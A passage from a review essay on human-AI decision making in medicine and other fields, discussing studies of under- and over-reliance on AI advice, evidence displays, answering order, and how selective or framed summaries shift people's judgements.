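The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference. By the paper's estimates, perfect use of the AI would have reduced the average error by about 0.08. The average error in the experiment was about 0.22, so the radiologists missed a large improvement.

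The two-error explanation fits the data much better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but they did not preregister those tests, and other explanations might fit just as well. The reference standard may also be flawed, because it came from a panel of radiologists who looked at the same images and may have shared some of the participants' mistakes. But shared mistakes would make the AI look less informative than it is, so the participants' neglect of it would be worse than the estimate suggests.

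The 84-year-old man's doctors already suspect a tumour because of a shadow on his X-ray. If the aid's 70% comes from the same X-ray, they shouldn't treat it as a second reason for suspicion, but they may not know which information the aid used.

### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists are bad at combining their opinion with the AI's, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's figure. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that the typical participant thought a false alarm half as bad as a missed case, which means acting when the probability of disease is above one in three.

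When a missed case costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As the cost rises, radiologists should be involved in up to half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's figure. The AI does best alone when it is confident, and radiologists do better than the AI when it is unsure, so a radiologist using the AI is the best choice in very few cases. The paper concludes that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI".

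This conclusion depends on the errors radiologists make when they combine the AI's opinion with their own. If they combined the two correctly, most of the costly cases should go to a radiologist with the AI, and only about a fifth to the AI alone, even when a missed case cost $10,000. Training people to allow for the overlap between the two opinions could therefore reverse the recommendation.

The result is also a calculation from past readings, for one condition at a time, and nobody has run a hospital this way. A radiologist who knew she received only the cases that were hard for the AI might read them differently. The model dates from 2019, and the researchers caution that their conclusion may not carry over to generative AI, where the aid gives reasons and the user can question it. Still, the result agrees with the proposal by Berger and colleagues to keep human and AI judgements separate,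 which they based on entirely different data.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

One explanation for why people neglect an aid's advice is that they dislike taking advice from machines. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this idea in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

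In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people moved further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the opposite finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, who showed people the algorithm's mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly presented advice without showing its track record. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the person's own judgement. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

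The radiologists were also professionals choosing between an algorithm's judgement and their own. Agarwal and colleagues say their finding resembles algorithm aversion, but distrust can't explain much of it. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. The paper also cites earlier evidence that experts under-respond to new information in general. If that is the cause, a second opinion from a colleague might have had just as little effect.

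### Following advice that is wrong

Other experiments found that specialists made errors by following an aid's wrong advice. In an early and widely cited one, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes it among studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

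In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI improved their performance overall. But experts also switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing a mistaken AI estimate, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had reported rates between 6% and 11%.

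We can't judge how well people resist bad advice from a rate as low as 7% unless we also know how often they received such advice. If an aid's bad advice leads an expert to abandon 7 correct judgements in every 100, the expert may have followed it 7 times out of 70, or 7 times out of 10.

In their final estimates, the pathologists gave slightly more weight to their own earlier figure than to the AI's. When they were short of time, they gave the AI's figure more weight, and their mistakes were larger but no more frequent. Pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided judgement.

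Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always say "I don't know". In one experiment, 44% of answers were "I don't know" when people had no AI, and 3% when they could consult one. In the other four, the share ranged from 17% to 41% without AI and was never above 8% with it. It made little difference whether people asked for the AI's answer or the screen displayed it automatically.

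The researchers designed the AI to give wrong answers. Leading models that they checked failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so people using those models would have made fewer mistakes. The experiments show how people respond to bad advice they have no reason to suspect, but don't measure how often people will get such advice.

People relied on the AI even when they would have answered correctly without it. When nothing was at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. Because people were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, access to it must have changed at least 18 of every 100 answers from right to wrong.

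In some of the experiments, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the version that reminded them of this before every question, people without AI were right 27% of the time, were wrong 32% of the time and said "I don't know" 41% of the time, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI were right 16% of the time, were wrong 76% of the time and said "I don't know" 8% of the time, losing about six cents per question.

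Marcoccia and colleagues think people with AI became willing to answer when less sure, but their figures could also mean, more simply, that these people were too confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with money at stake reported an average of 73.5 out of 100 with AI and 37.7 without it. Under the payment rule, anyone more than 50% sure should answer, so participants with AI may have made a reasonable choice given how confident they felt. If so, encouraging people to say "I don't know" wouldn't help much, and they would need a better idea of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

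Shaw and Nave's experiments are a harder test of that excuse, because people could have spotted the errors by thinking. They failed to do so about 80% of the time, according to Hackaday's *Are We Surrendering Our Thinking to Machines* (2026), a second-hand report of the study. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Doctors with language models

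Trials that give doctors a language model have also found both too much reliance on its advice and too little. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access therefore gained about a ninth of the possible improvement, if they gained anything. They seem to have given the model too little weight, although the scores alone don't show whether they rejected good answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

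A newer trial tested an aid that makes suggestions without being asked. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In just over half of the consultations, the aid listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 62% of consultations without the aid and 75% with it.

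The trial has an unusually good control for over-reliance. The aid also ran in the background during consultations where the doctor couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake as the aid on their own. These are the consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched a leading suggestion from the aid:

| Aid's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Visible to the doctor |
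|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who saw the aid's wrong suggestion gave that diagnosis 57% of the time, but doctors for whom the suggestion was hidden also gave it 40% of the time, probably because the same symptoms misled them too. The aid's own effect is therefore closer to 17 percentage points than 57, and even the 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

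The table also suggests that the doctors couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Seeing a suggestion raised the doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. The doctors improved overall because the aid was right more often than not.

Other features of the trial favour the aid. Doctors without it could not look anything up, as they normally would, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the aid. The aid seemed to help most on the hardest cases, but Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unaided doctors had got wrong. Some cases will have looked hard only because a few doctors happened to do badly on them, and results on those would improve even if the aid were useless.

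*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first unaided, then after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning. Newly trained doctors and doctors from outside hematology improved significantly after seeing the list, but blood specialists, who had scored higher unaided, did not. Reading the model's reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

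The paper also reports that "biased" output from the model, meaning a list without the right diagnosis, greatly increased the odds that a doctor would fail to improve (odds ratio 46, confidence interval from about 6 to more than 5,800). This is a poor measure of how often the model misled doctors, because Yu and colleagues counted unchanged answers together with worse ones. A doctor who saw ten wrong diagnoses and sensibly kept her own answer would count as failing to improve. The doctors also rated these lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed anything wrong when they used the lists.

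Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors who had been trained about AI still followed a model's mistaken advice, so such training may not be enough to protect them.

### How both can be true

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how good the advice was, because the same behaviour can look stubborn when the aid is usually right and gullible when it is usually wrong. Someone might disagree with an aid on 100 yes-or-no questions and switch to its answer 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the aid is right on 80 of the questions, she turns down 48 right answers and accepts 8 wrong ones. If it is right on only 5, she turns down 3 right answers and accepts 38 wrong ones.

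The radiologists had an aid that was better than most of them, while the people answering film questions had one that was almost always wrong. Moderate trust would have been too little for the radiologists' aid and far too much for the other. People can adjust their trust only if they learn how often the aid is right, and doctors often don't find out.

Confidence in one's own judgement also affects how much weight the aid's advice gets. People who answered film questions without AI and with no money at stake reported an average confidence of only 30 out of 100, so they had no strong opinion to weigh against the AI's answer. Specialists usually have an opinion already, which would explain why the less experienced doctors gained most from the list of blood diseases and why the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But confident people can also misjudge advice. Radiologists who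 were confident that a condition was absent still changed their assessments when they saw the AI's figure, which on average made them less accurate.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may also matter, since answering first can make them stubborn. The participants with film questions could consult the AI before forming any view.

One person reading one image can give an aid's advice both too little weight and too much. The right weight depends on how accurate the aid is and how much it adds to what she already knows. If a highly accurate aid has read the same image in the same way she has, it adds nothing, so she should not become more certain. A less accurate aid that has read an unrelated test may warrant a larger shift than she makes. The radiologists' b of 0.26 is low as a response to new evidence but still too high as a response to evidence they had already used.

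General advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, is therefore unlikely to help, because it would correct one mistake and make the other worse. Telling a doctor what information the aid used and how well it has done on similar patients would be more useful.

### An aid that can hold back

Another way to limit the damage is to have the aid stay silent when it is unsure. The X-ray results suggest this could work, because the AI's uncertain predictions did harm and its confident ones helped. Yu and colleagues recommend withholding a language model's output when its confidence falls below a threshold, or having it say "I am not sure", although they didn't test either with their doctors.

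Whether it helps to withhold an aid's advice on uncertain cases depends on how well people do on those cases on their own. Suppose an aid is right on 57 of the 60 cases where it is confident and 23 of the 40 where it is not. Someone who always follows it gets 80 out of 100 right. If the aid gives no advice on the 40 uncertain cases and she gets 28 of them right, her total rises to 85. But if the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for her, and she gets only 20 right, her total falls to 77. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists outperformed the AI on the images where it was unsure, so withholding its figures for those images should help.

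The absence of advice can also influence a doctor. If she knows that the aid gives advice only when it is confident, she will realise that a case without advice is a hard one. She might take more care, or she might order tests that the patient doesn't need. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that selective systems could change what people expect of a case, but their calculation leaves this out. If an aid usually flags tumours, there is the opposite danger that a doctor will take the absence of a flag as a sign that there is no tumour.

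A threshold is useless if the aid is confident when it is wrong, as chatbots can be. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who hand a question to a chatbot may inherit its inability to withhold an answer. If so, an AI that sometimes said "I don't know" might make its users more willing to say it too. Their design could easily test this by replacing some of the AI's wrong answers with "I don't know".

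### An experiment that would settle it

No single study has varied every factor that could explain why people sometimes neglect an aid's advice and sometimes over-rely on it. An experiment that did so would start by having doctors read the same cases with and without the aid, several weeks apart, and give a probability each time. Like the trial of simulated consultations, it would also record what the aid suggested in the unaided readings without showing the doctors, so that mistakes they shared with the aid but made on their own didn't count as over-reliance.

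The researchers would then vary how often the aid was right, for example 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and tell only some of the doctors how accurate it was. If doctors over-rely on an aid mainly because they don't know its accuracy, the informed doctors should follow the poor aid less and the good one more than the other doctors do. If they over-rely on it because they don't bother to think, the information should make little difference.

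Researchers would also vary the evidence behind the aid's advice. Some doctors would get advice based on the X-ray in front of them, and others would get equally accurate advice based on a blood test they hadn't seen. Doctors who understand that the X-ray advice overlaps with what they have already seen should revise their judgement much more for the blood test. If doctors revised their judgement equally for both, that would be direct evidence of double counting, which Agarwal and colleagues could only infer from a statistical model.

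In a final comparison, some doctors and some versions of the aid could answer "can't tell yet". Scoring accuracy alone would reward lucky guesses, so the researchers would need to score these answers by how much each kind of mistake would harm the patient. They could do all of this with old cases whose outcome is known. With cases like the shadow on the old man's X-ray, they could still measure whether doctors changed their judgement less in response to advice they had effectively heard already, but only a later diagnosis could show whether they had changed it by the right amount.

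## Whether showing evidence, or judging first, works better than a recommendation

If people use recommendations badly, a designer can change what the aid shows or when it shows it. A recommendation-driven aid names a favourite answer. Miller proposed a hypothesis-driven aid, which only shows the evidence for and against each answer. Another option is to keep the recommendation but make people answer before they see it. Experiments have found some advantage for each design, but the advantage depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong.

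### Evidence in place of a verdict

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge the prices of 12 houses from six features, such as age, location and quality of construction. Their hypothesis-driven aid shows how strongly each feature counts for or against one price band, say "high". The user can look at "medium" and "low" in the same way, and then divides 100 points among the three bands according to how likely she thinks each one is.

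A comparison group saw the aid's prediction and the evidence for it. Another group saw the evidence without the prediction, so they had to work out which price band the evidence was about.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
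| Disagreed with the aid when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for every band accepted far fewer of the aid's wrong answers than people who saw a prediction, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. Showing only the evidence for the hidden prediction worked badly, because many people couldn't interpret it and relied on their own ideas about houses instead.

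Le and colleagues calculated Brier scores from each person's confidence in their chosen answer. Anyone who put 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25, better than all three groups. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether any of these displays helped.

A bigger problem is that Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the aid was wrong about half of them, which makes rejecting its predictions unusually useful. Suppose people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right band. The second assumption favours the evidence display. If the aid were right half the time, people would get 61% of houses right with evidence for every band and 54% with a prediction. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get 73% right with evidence and 77% with a prediction. The two designs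 would do equally well if the aid were right about 76% of the time.

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices in writing. People shown evidence for every band used it more than the other groups used theirs, and they noticed when two bands had similar support. One person, torn between "low" and "medium", chose "medium" because its evidence was more balanced. But the display could also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and some of it counted strongly against "high", so everyone chose "medium".

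### A second test with no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea again and found no benefit. The 375 participants each read profiles of four real people. Each profile listed 20 characteristics, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time. Participants estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income, and received a bigger bonus for better estimates. The hypothesis-driven aid had one button for evidence that the person earned more than the median and another for evidence against.

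| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.200 | 41 |
| The model's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| The probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but nothing in the results suggests that the buttons helped.

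Only 57 of the 91 people who had the buttons opened the evidence for all four cases. When participants described how they had decided, those with no aid mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 for those with the buttons. Kornowicz suggests that people with an aid had handed over some of the thinking, which the design is supposed to prevent. They may also have had less reason to list characteristics that the aid had already listed.

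The simplest explanation for the different results is that the aids had different error rates. Kornowicz's model was right in about 75% of cases, close to the accuracy at which the two designs should tie, judging by Le and colleagues' figures. Le and colleagues' aid also recommended a single price band, so a user couldn't tell whether another band was almost as likely. Kornowicz's gave a probability, so a user who saw 55% could tell that the prediction was uncertain without any further evidence.

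Other differences could have mattered too. Kornowicz's participants had 20 characteristics to consider instead of six, and those with the buttons had to ask for the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start. Neither experiment can separate these causes, and there is no test with patients' images to help do so. Le, Miller and colleagues had built a hypothesis-driven aid for skin cancer, but Kornowicz reported in November 2024 that it had not yet been tested empirically.

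### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

An aid may also change which mistakes people make without changing how many, an effect that accuracy can hide. Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* using signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone can tell the cases apart in a yes-or-no judgement from how much evidence they need to say yes.

Imagine a forensic analyst who decides whether digital files match a suspect. Her hit rate, H, is the share of real matches that she accepts. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-matches that she accepts. Then

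sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling matches from non-matches. A lower c means she accepts a match on weaker evidence.

Suppose two analysts each examine 100 real matches and 100 non-matches:

| | Real matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Correct out of 200 | d′ | c |
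|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 60 | 23 | 137 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Lenient analyst | 77 | 40 | 137 | 0.99 | −0.24 |

The two analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling the files apart, but the lenient one makes 40 false accusations and misses 23 matches, while the cautious one makes 23 false accusations and misses 40 matches. If a false accusation does five times as much harm as a missed match, the lenient analyst's mistakes do 223 units of harm and the cautious analyst's do 155. If a missed match is five times as harmful, the totals swap. Where to set the threshold is therefore a value judgement, and an aid that lowers the threshold changes that judgement without anyone having decided to.

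Benk and Miller's 290 participants, all members of the public, did a word puzzle with the same structure. They saw 16 words and had to decide whether a particular theme was really there or only seemed to be. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The aid's outputs came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. One group worked alone, and the other four each saw a different version of the aid:

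| Version of the aid | Change in c compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or overall sensitivity. But the groups that saw a recommendation accepted themes on weaker evidence than people who worked alone. People who saw a plain recommendation or one with an explanation accepted themes on even weaker evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. The hypothesis-driven group and people who worked alone showed no such change. Sensitivity improved with practice in every group, and most in the hypothesis-driven group.

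The plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven aid, which shows evidence, may not differ in their effect, because the gap between −0.19 and −0.09 is small when each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The recommendation with an explanation differs more clearly from the other two.

Calling the shift a "hidden bias" also assumes that people's original threshold was right. Benk and Miller's baseline estimate of c was 1.16, which is very cautious. The recommendations moved people towards 0, which would be the best value if half the themes were real and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. A lower threshold is worrying in forensic work, where false accusations do more harm than misses, but it might be an improvement in cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal.

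Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. This doesn't quite follow, because the relevant test is whether recommendations moved knowledgeable people as far as they moved everyone else. Knowing a lot about word puzzles is also very different from being a forensic scientist.

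### Whether reasons help

The largest shift in Benk and Miller's study came from a recommendation with an explanation, which suggests that reasons can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests the same. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the aid more, and the aid was right 75% of the time. Showing participants that the aid's photo-based and specification-based assessments conflicted didn't change their decisions.

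Results from radiologists look more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

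| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was sound. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The table gives limited support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned this way. The reasoning had no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4 was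 right in every format or wrong in every format, but a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured it.

The poor result for the list matters for hypothesis-driven aids because a list of possible diagnoses resembles one, although it puts a favourite at the top and gives no evidence against any option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may feel complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. An evidence display could have the same effect, since it also covers a fixed set of answers. But the difference in how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses may be partly due to which cases GPT-4 happened to get wrong. Its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and in four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of the extra errors may have been especially plausible.

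All these explanations came from the model. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people may do better with evidence they can read for themselves. In the study, 208 people assessed claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents it had used. They could click to open the documents, but the researchers had removed the names of the sources. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

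Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, so they could often tell the two apart. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably led more people to open it.

Neither explanations that justified the verdict nor explanations of why the model was uncertain made a detectable difference to how often people used the verdicts. Explanations did reduce how often people opened all the documents, from 83% of the time without one to between 55% and 57% with one. Someone who reads only the explanation depends on the model having summarised the documents fairly.

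Warren and colleagues gave every group the documents, so they can't show how much the documents contributed to people's success. In pilot interviews, when people had unlimited time and were asked simply whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people pay attention to the AI. The pilot results suggest that an AI's verdict may add little when the evidence is short and nearly settles the question.

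This may be why the documents seem to have been more useful than Kornowicz's evidence. A document about wind turbines lets a reader check the claim. A chart showing that a model treated a university degree as a sign of high income describes how the model used its data, but gives the reader little new to check.

### Arguments for both answers

A language model can also argue for each answer, which makes its explanation less one-sided and closer to a hypothesis-driven aid. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an already old model. Participants answered one question each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer first, then discussed the question with the model. Before the discussion, half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

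People who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model's own first answers. The planned analyses showed no reliable benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model's first answer was wrong. But people who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329.

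Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, but the researchers found no sign that it made them more selective about when to move. In signal detection terms, the arguments seem to have raised the threshold for accepting the model's answer more than they improved people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. That helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, much as in the house-price experiment.

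Questioning the model may have been more useful. Each participant had one question on which the model's first answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. But looking for more evidence isn't always enough. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

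### Answering before the aid does

Cognitive forcing changes when people see the recommendation, but not the recommendation itself. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Kornowicz, their designs reduced over-reliance but didn't lead to better decisions than an ordinary recommendation with an explanation. Le and colleagues add that these designs can take more time and that people trust them less.

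In a 2022 study, Gajos and Lena Mamykina showed people the explanation but never the recommendation. People made better decisions and learned more about the subject. Le and colleagues' version of the same design did badly, with people rejecting 41% of correct predictions. Le and colleagues think the explanations in the 2022 study pointed more clearly to an answer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports the most direct test of order. The trial randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to work with doctors. In both groups, it then pointed out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, and commented on each.

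Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports that doctors scored an average of 75% with ordinary reference tools, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor went first. The AI alone scored 87%, though a later paper, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gives this figure as 90%. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports an overall gap of 3 percentage points between the two orders, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

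The group that saw the AI's view first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. It also took less time per case (631 seconds compared with 688), although that difference was not significant in the main analysis. Doctors who answered first still gained from seeing the AI's view afterwards. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12.

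These results don't show that seeing an AI's answer first is generally safe. The AI scored higher than the doctors working without it, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same influence would have done more harm. The cases were also written descriptions, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts.

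The doctors also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. Their recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 24% when the AI had.

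A second opinion that copies the first adds little, and it can do harm if the doctor takes it as confirmation. Suppose she thinks the old man's shadow is an infection and types that in, and the AI then lists infection first. If its answer depends on hers, treating it as confirmation counts her own opinion twice. The designer could avoid this by having the AI assess the case from the patient's notes alone and hiding its assessment until the doctor has written down hers.

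Other medical evidence suggests that early advice can be useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research finding that suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from clinician to AI or from AI to clinician. Neither finding rules out a short unaided judgement first, as long as the doctor stays willing to change her mind.

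### What the extra effort buys

These designs add only seconds to a decision, but those seconds can be a large share of the time it takes. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven aid and 28.9 with a plain recommendation. An extra 20 seconds hardly matters to a family deciding about surgery, but it would add more than half an hour to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays.

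Rejecting good advice can cause mistakes as well as waste time. If an aid is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did in the house-price experiment, those who see evidence for every answer will make at least 4 more mistakes per 100 cases than those who see a recommendation. A hospital that has found an aid to be this accurate on its own patients would need a strong reason to hide the recommendation. It would have one if the aid's rare mistakes did much more harm than the mistakes doctors make by ignoring it.

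The case for showing evidence is stronger when the aid is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong. Participants in Le and colleagues' study avoided many bad predictions, and those in Recchia and colleagues' study did better on the questions the model had got wrong. A doctor using a general chatbot on an unusual case is closer to this situation than to that of a radiologist with a tested X-ray reader. She would benefit most from evidence she can check without the chatbot, such as a laboratory result or the original study.

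Miller intended hypothesis-driven aids for experts making rare, high-stakes decisions. But Le and colleagues, Kornowicz, and Benk and Miller all tested them on members of the public, who judged house prices, incomes and word puzzles. Specialists may know which findings to discount and may think of a diagnosis the display leaves out, but they may also have stronger opinions to defend and more skill at finding evidence for them.

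## How selected and framed evidence moves judgement

Readers of an evidence display reach their own verdict, but its designer decides which findings to show, which to put first and how to word them. Each of these choices can change a reader's mind even when every statement is true. The choices matter more for chatbots and search engines, because an answer of a few sentences has to leave out most of the evidence.

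### Four true findings, two conclusions

Suppose the shadow on the 84-year-old man's X-ray is either a tumour or the scar of an old infection, and his doctors start by thinking the two equally likely. His notes contain four relevant findings, with these invented likelihood ratios:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio for a tumour |
|---|---|
| He smoked until he was 60 | 3 |
| The shadow has grown since last year | 4 |
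| He had tuberculosis as a young man | 1/3 |
| The shadow contains calcium | 1/4 |

If the findings are independent once the cause is fixed, they cancel out (3 × 4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1) and the chance of a tumour stays at 50%. A doctor who sees only the first two will reach odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. If she sees only the last two, she will reach 1 to 12, or 8%. In both cases, what she read is true and her sums are right, so reasoning more carefully about what is on the screen wouldn't help. She would need to know how the aid chose the findings. If she knew that it listed only those pointing to a tumour, she could look for the others.

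People often give extra weight to what they see first, an effect known as anchoring. Order shouldn't affect the doctor's judgement this way, because the four ratios have the same product in any order. The order also determines which findings she knows about if she is called away after reading only two.

An aid can keep all four findings and change only their wording. It can say "he smoked until he was 60" or "he has not smoked for 24 years", which are the same fact. If the shadow has gone from 10 to 12 millimetres across, the aid can report that it has grown by a fifth or by two millimetres.

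*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of framing. Attribute framing describes one feature in positive or negative terms, as when a surgeon gives an operation's 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate. Goal framing stresses either what someone gains by acting or what they lose by not acting. Risky-choice framing describes possible outcomes as gains or losses, which can change whether people prefer a safe option or a gamble.

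### One-sided summaries of the same search results

Search engines now often put an AI summary on the results page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how a one-sided summary affects readers when the evidence it leaves out is still on the page. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

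A fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from the same results after being told to stress only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then said what they thought of the product or practice, how likely they were to use it themselves, and what they thought of a related policy. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each summary moved people compared with no summary. A plus sign means a shift towards the "benefit" side.

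| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
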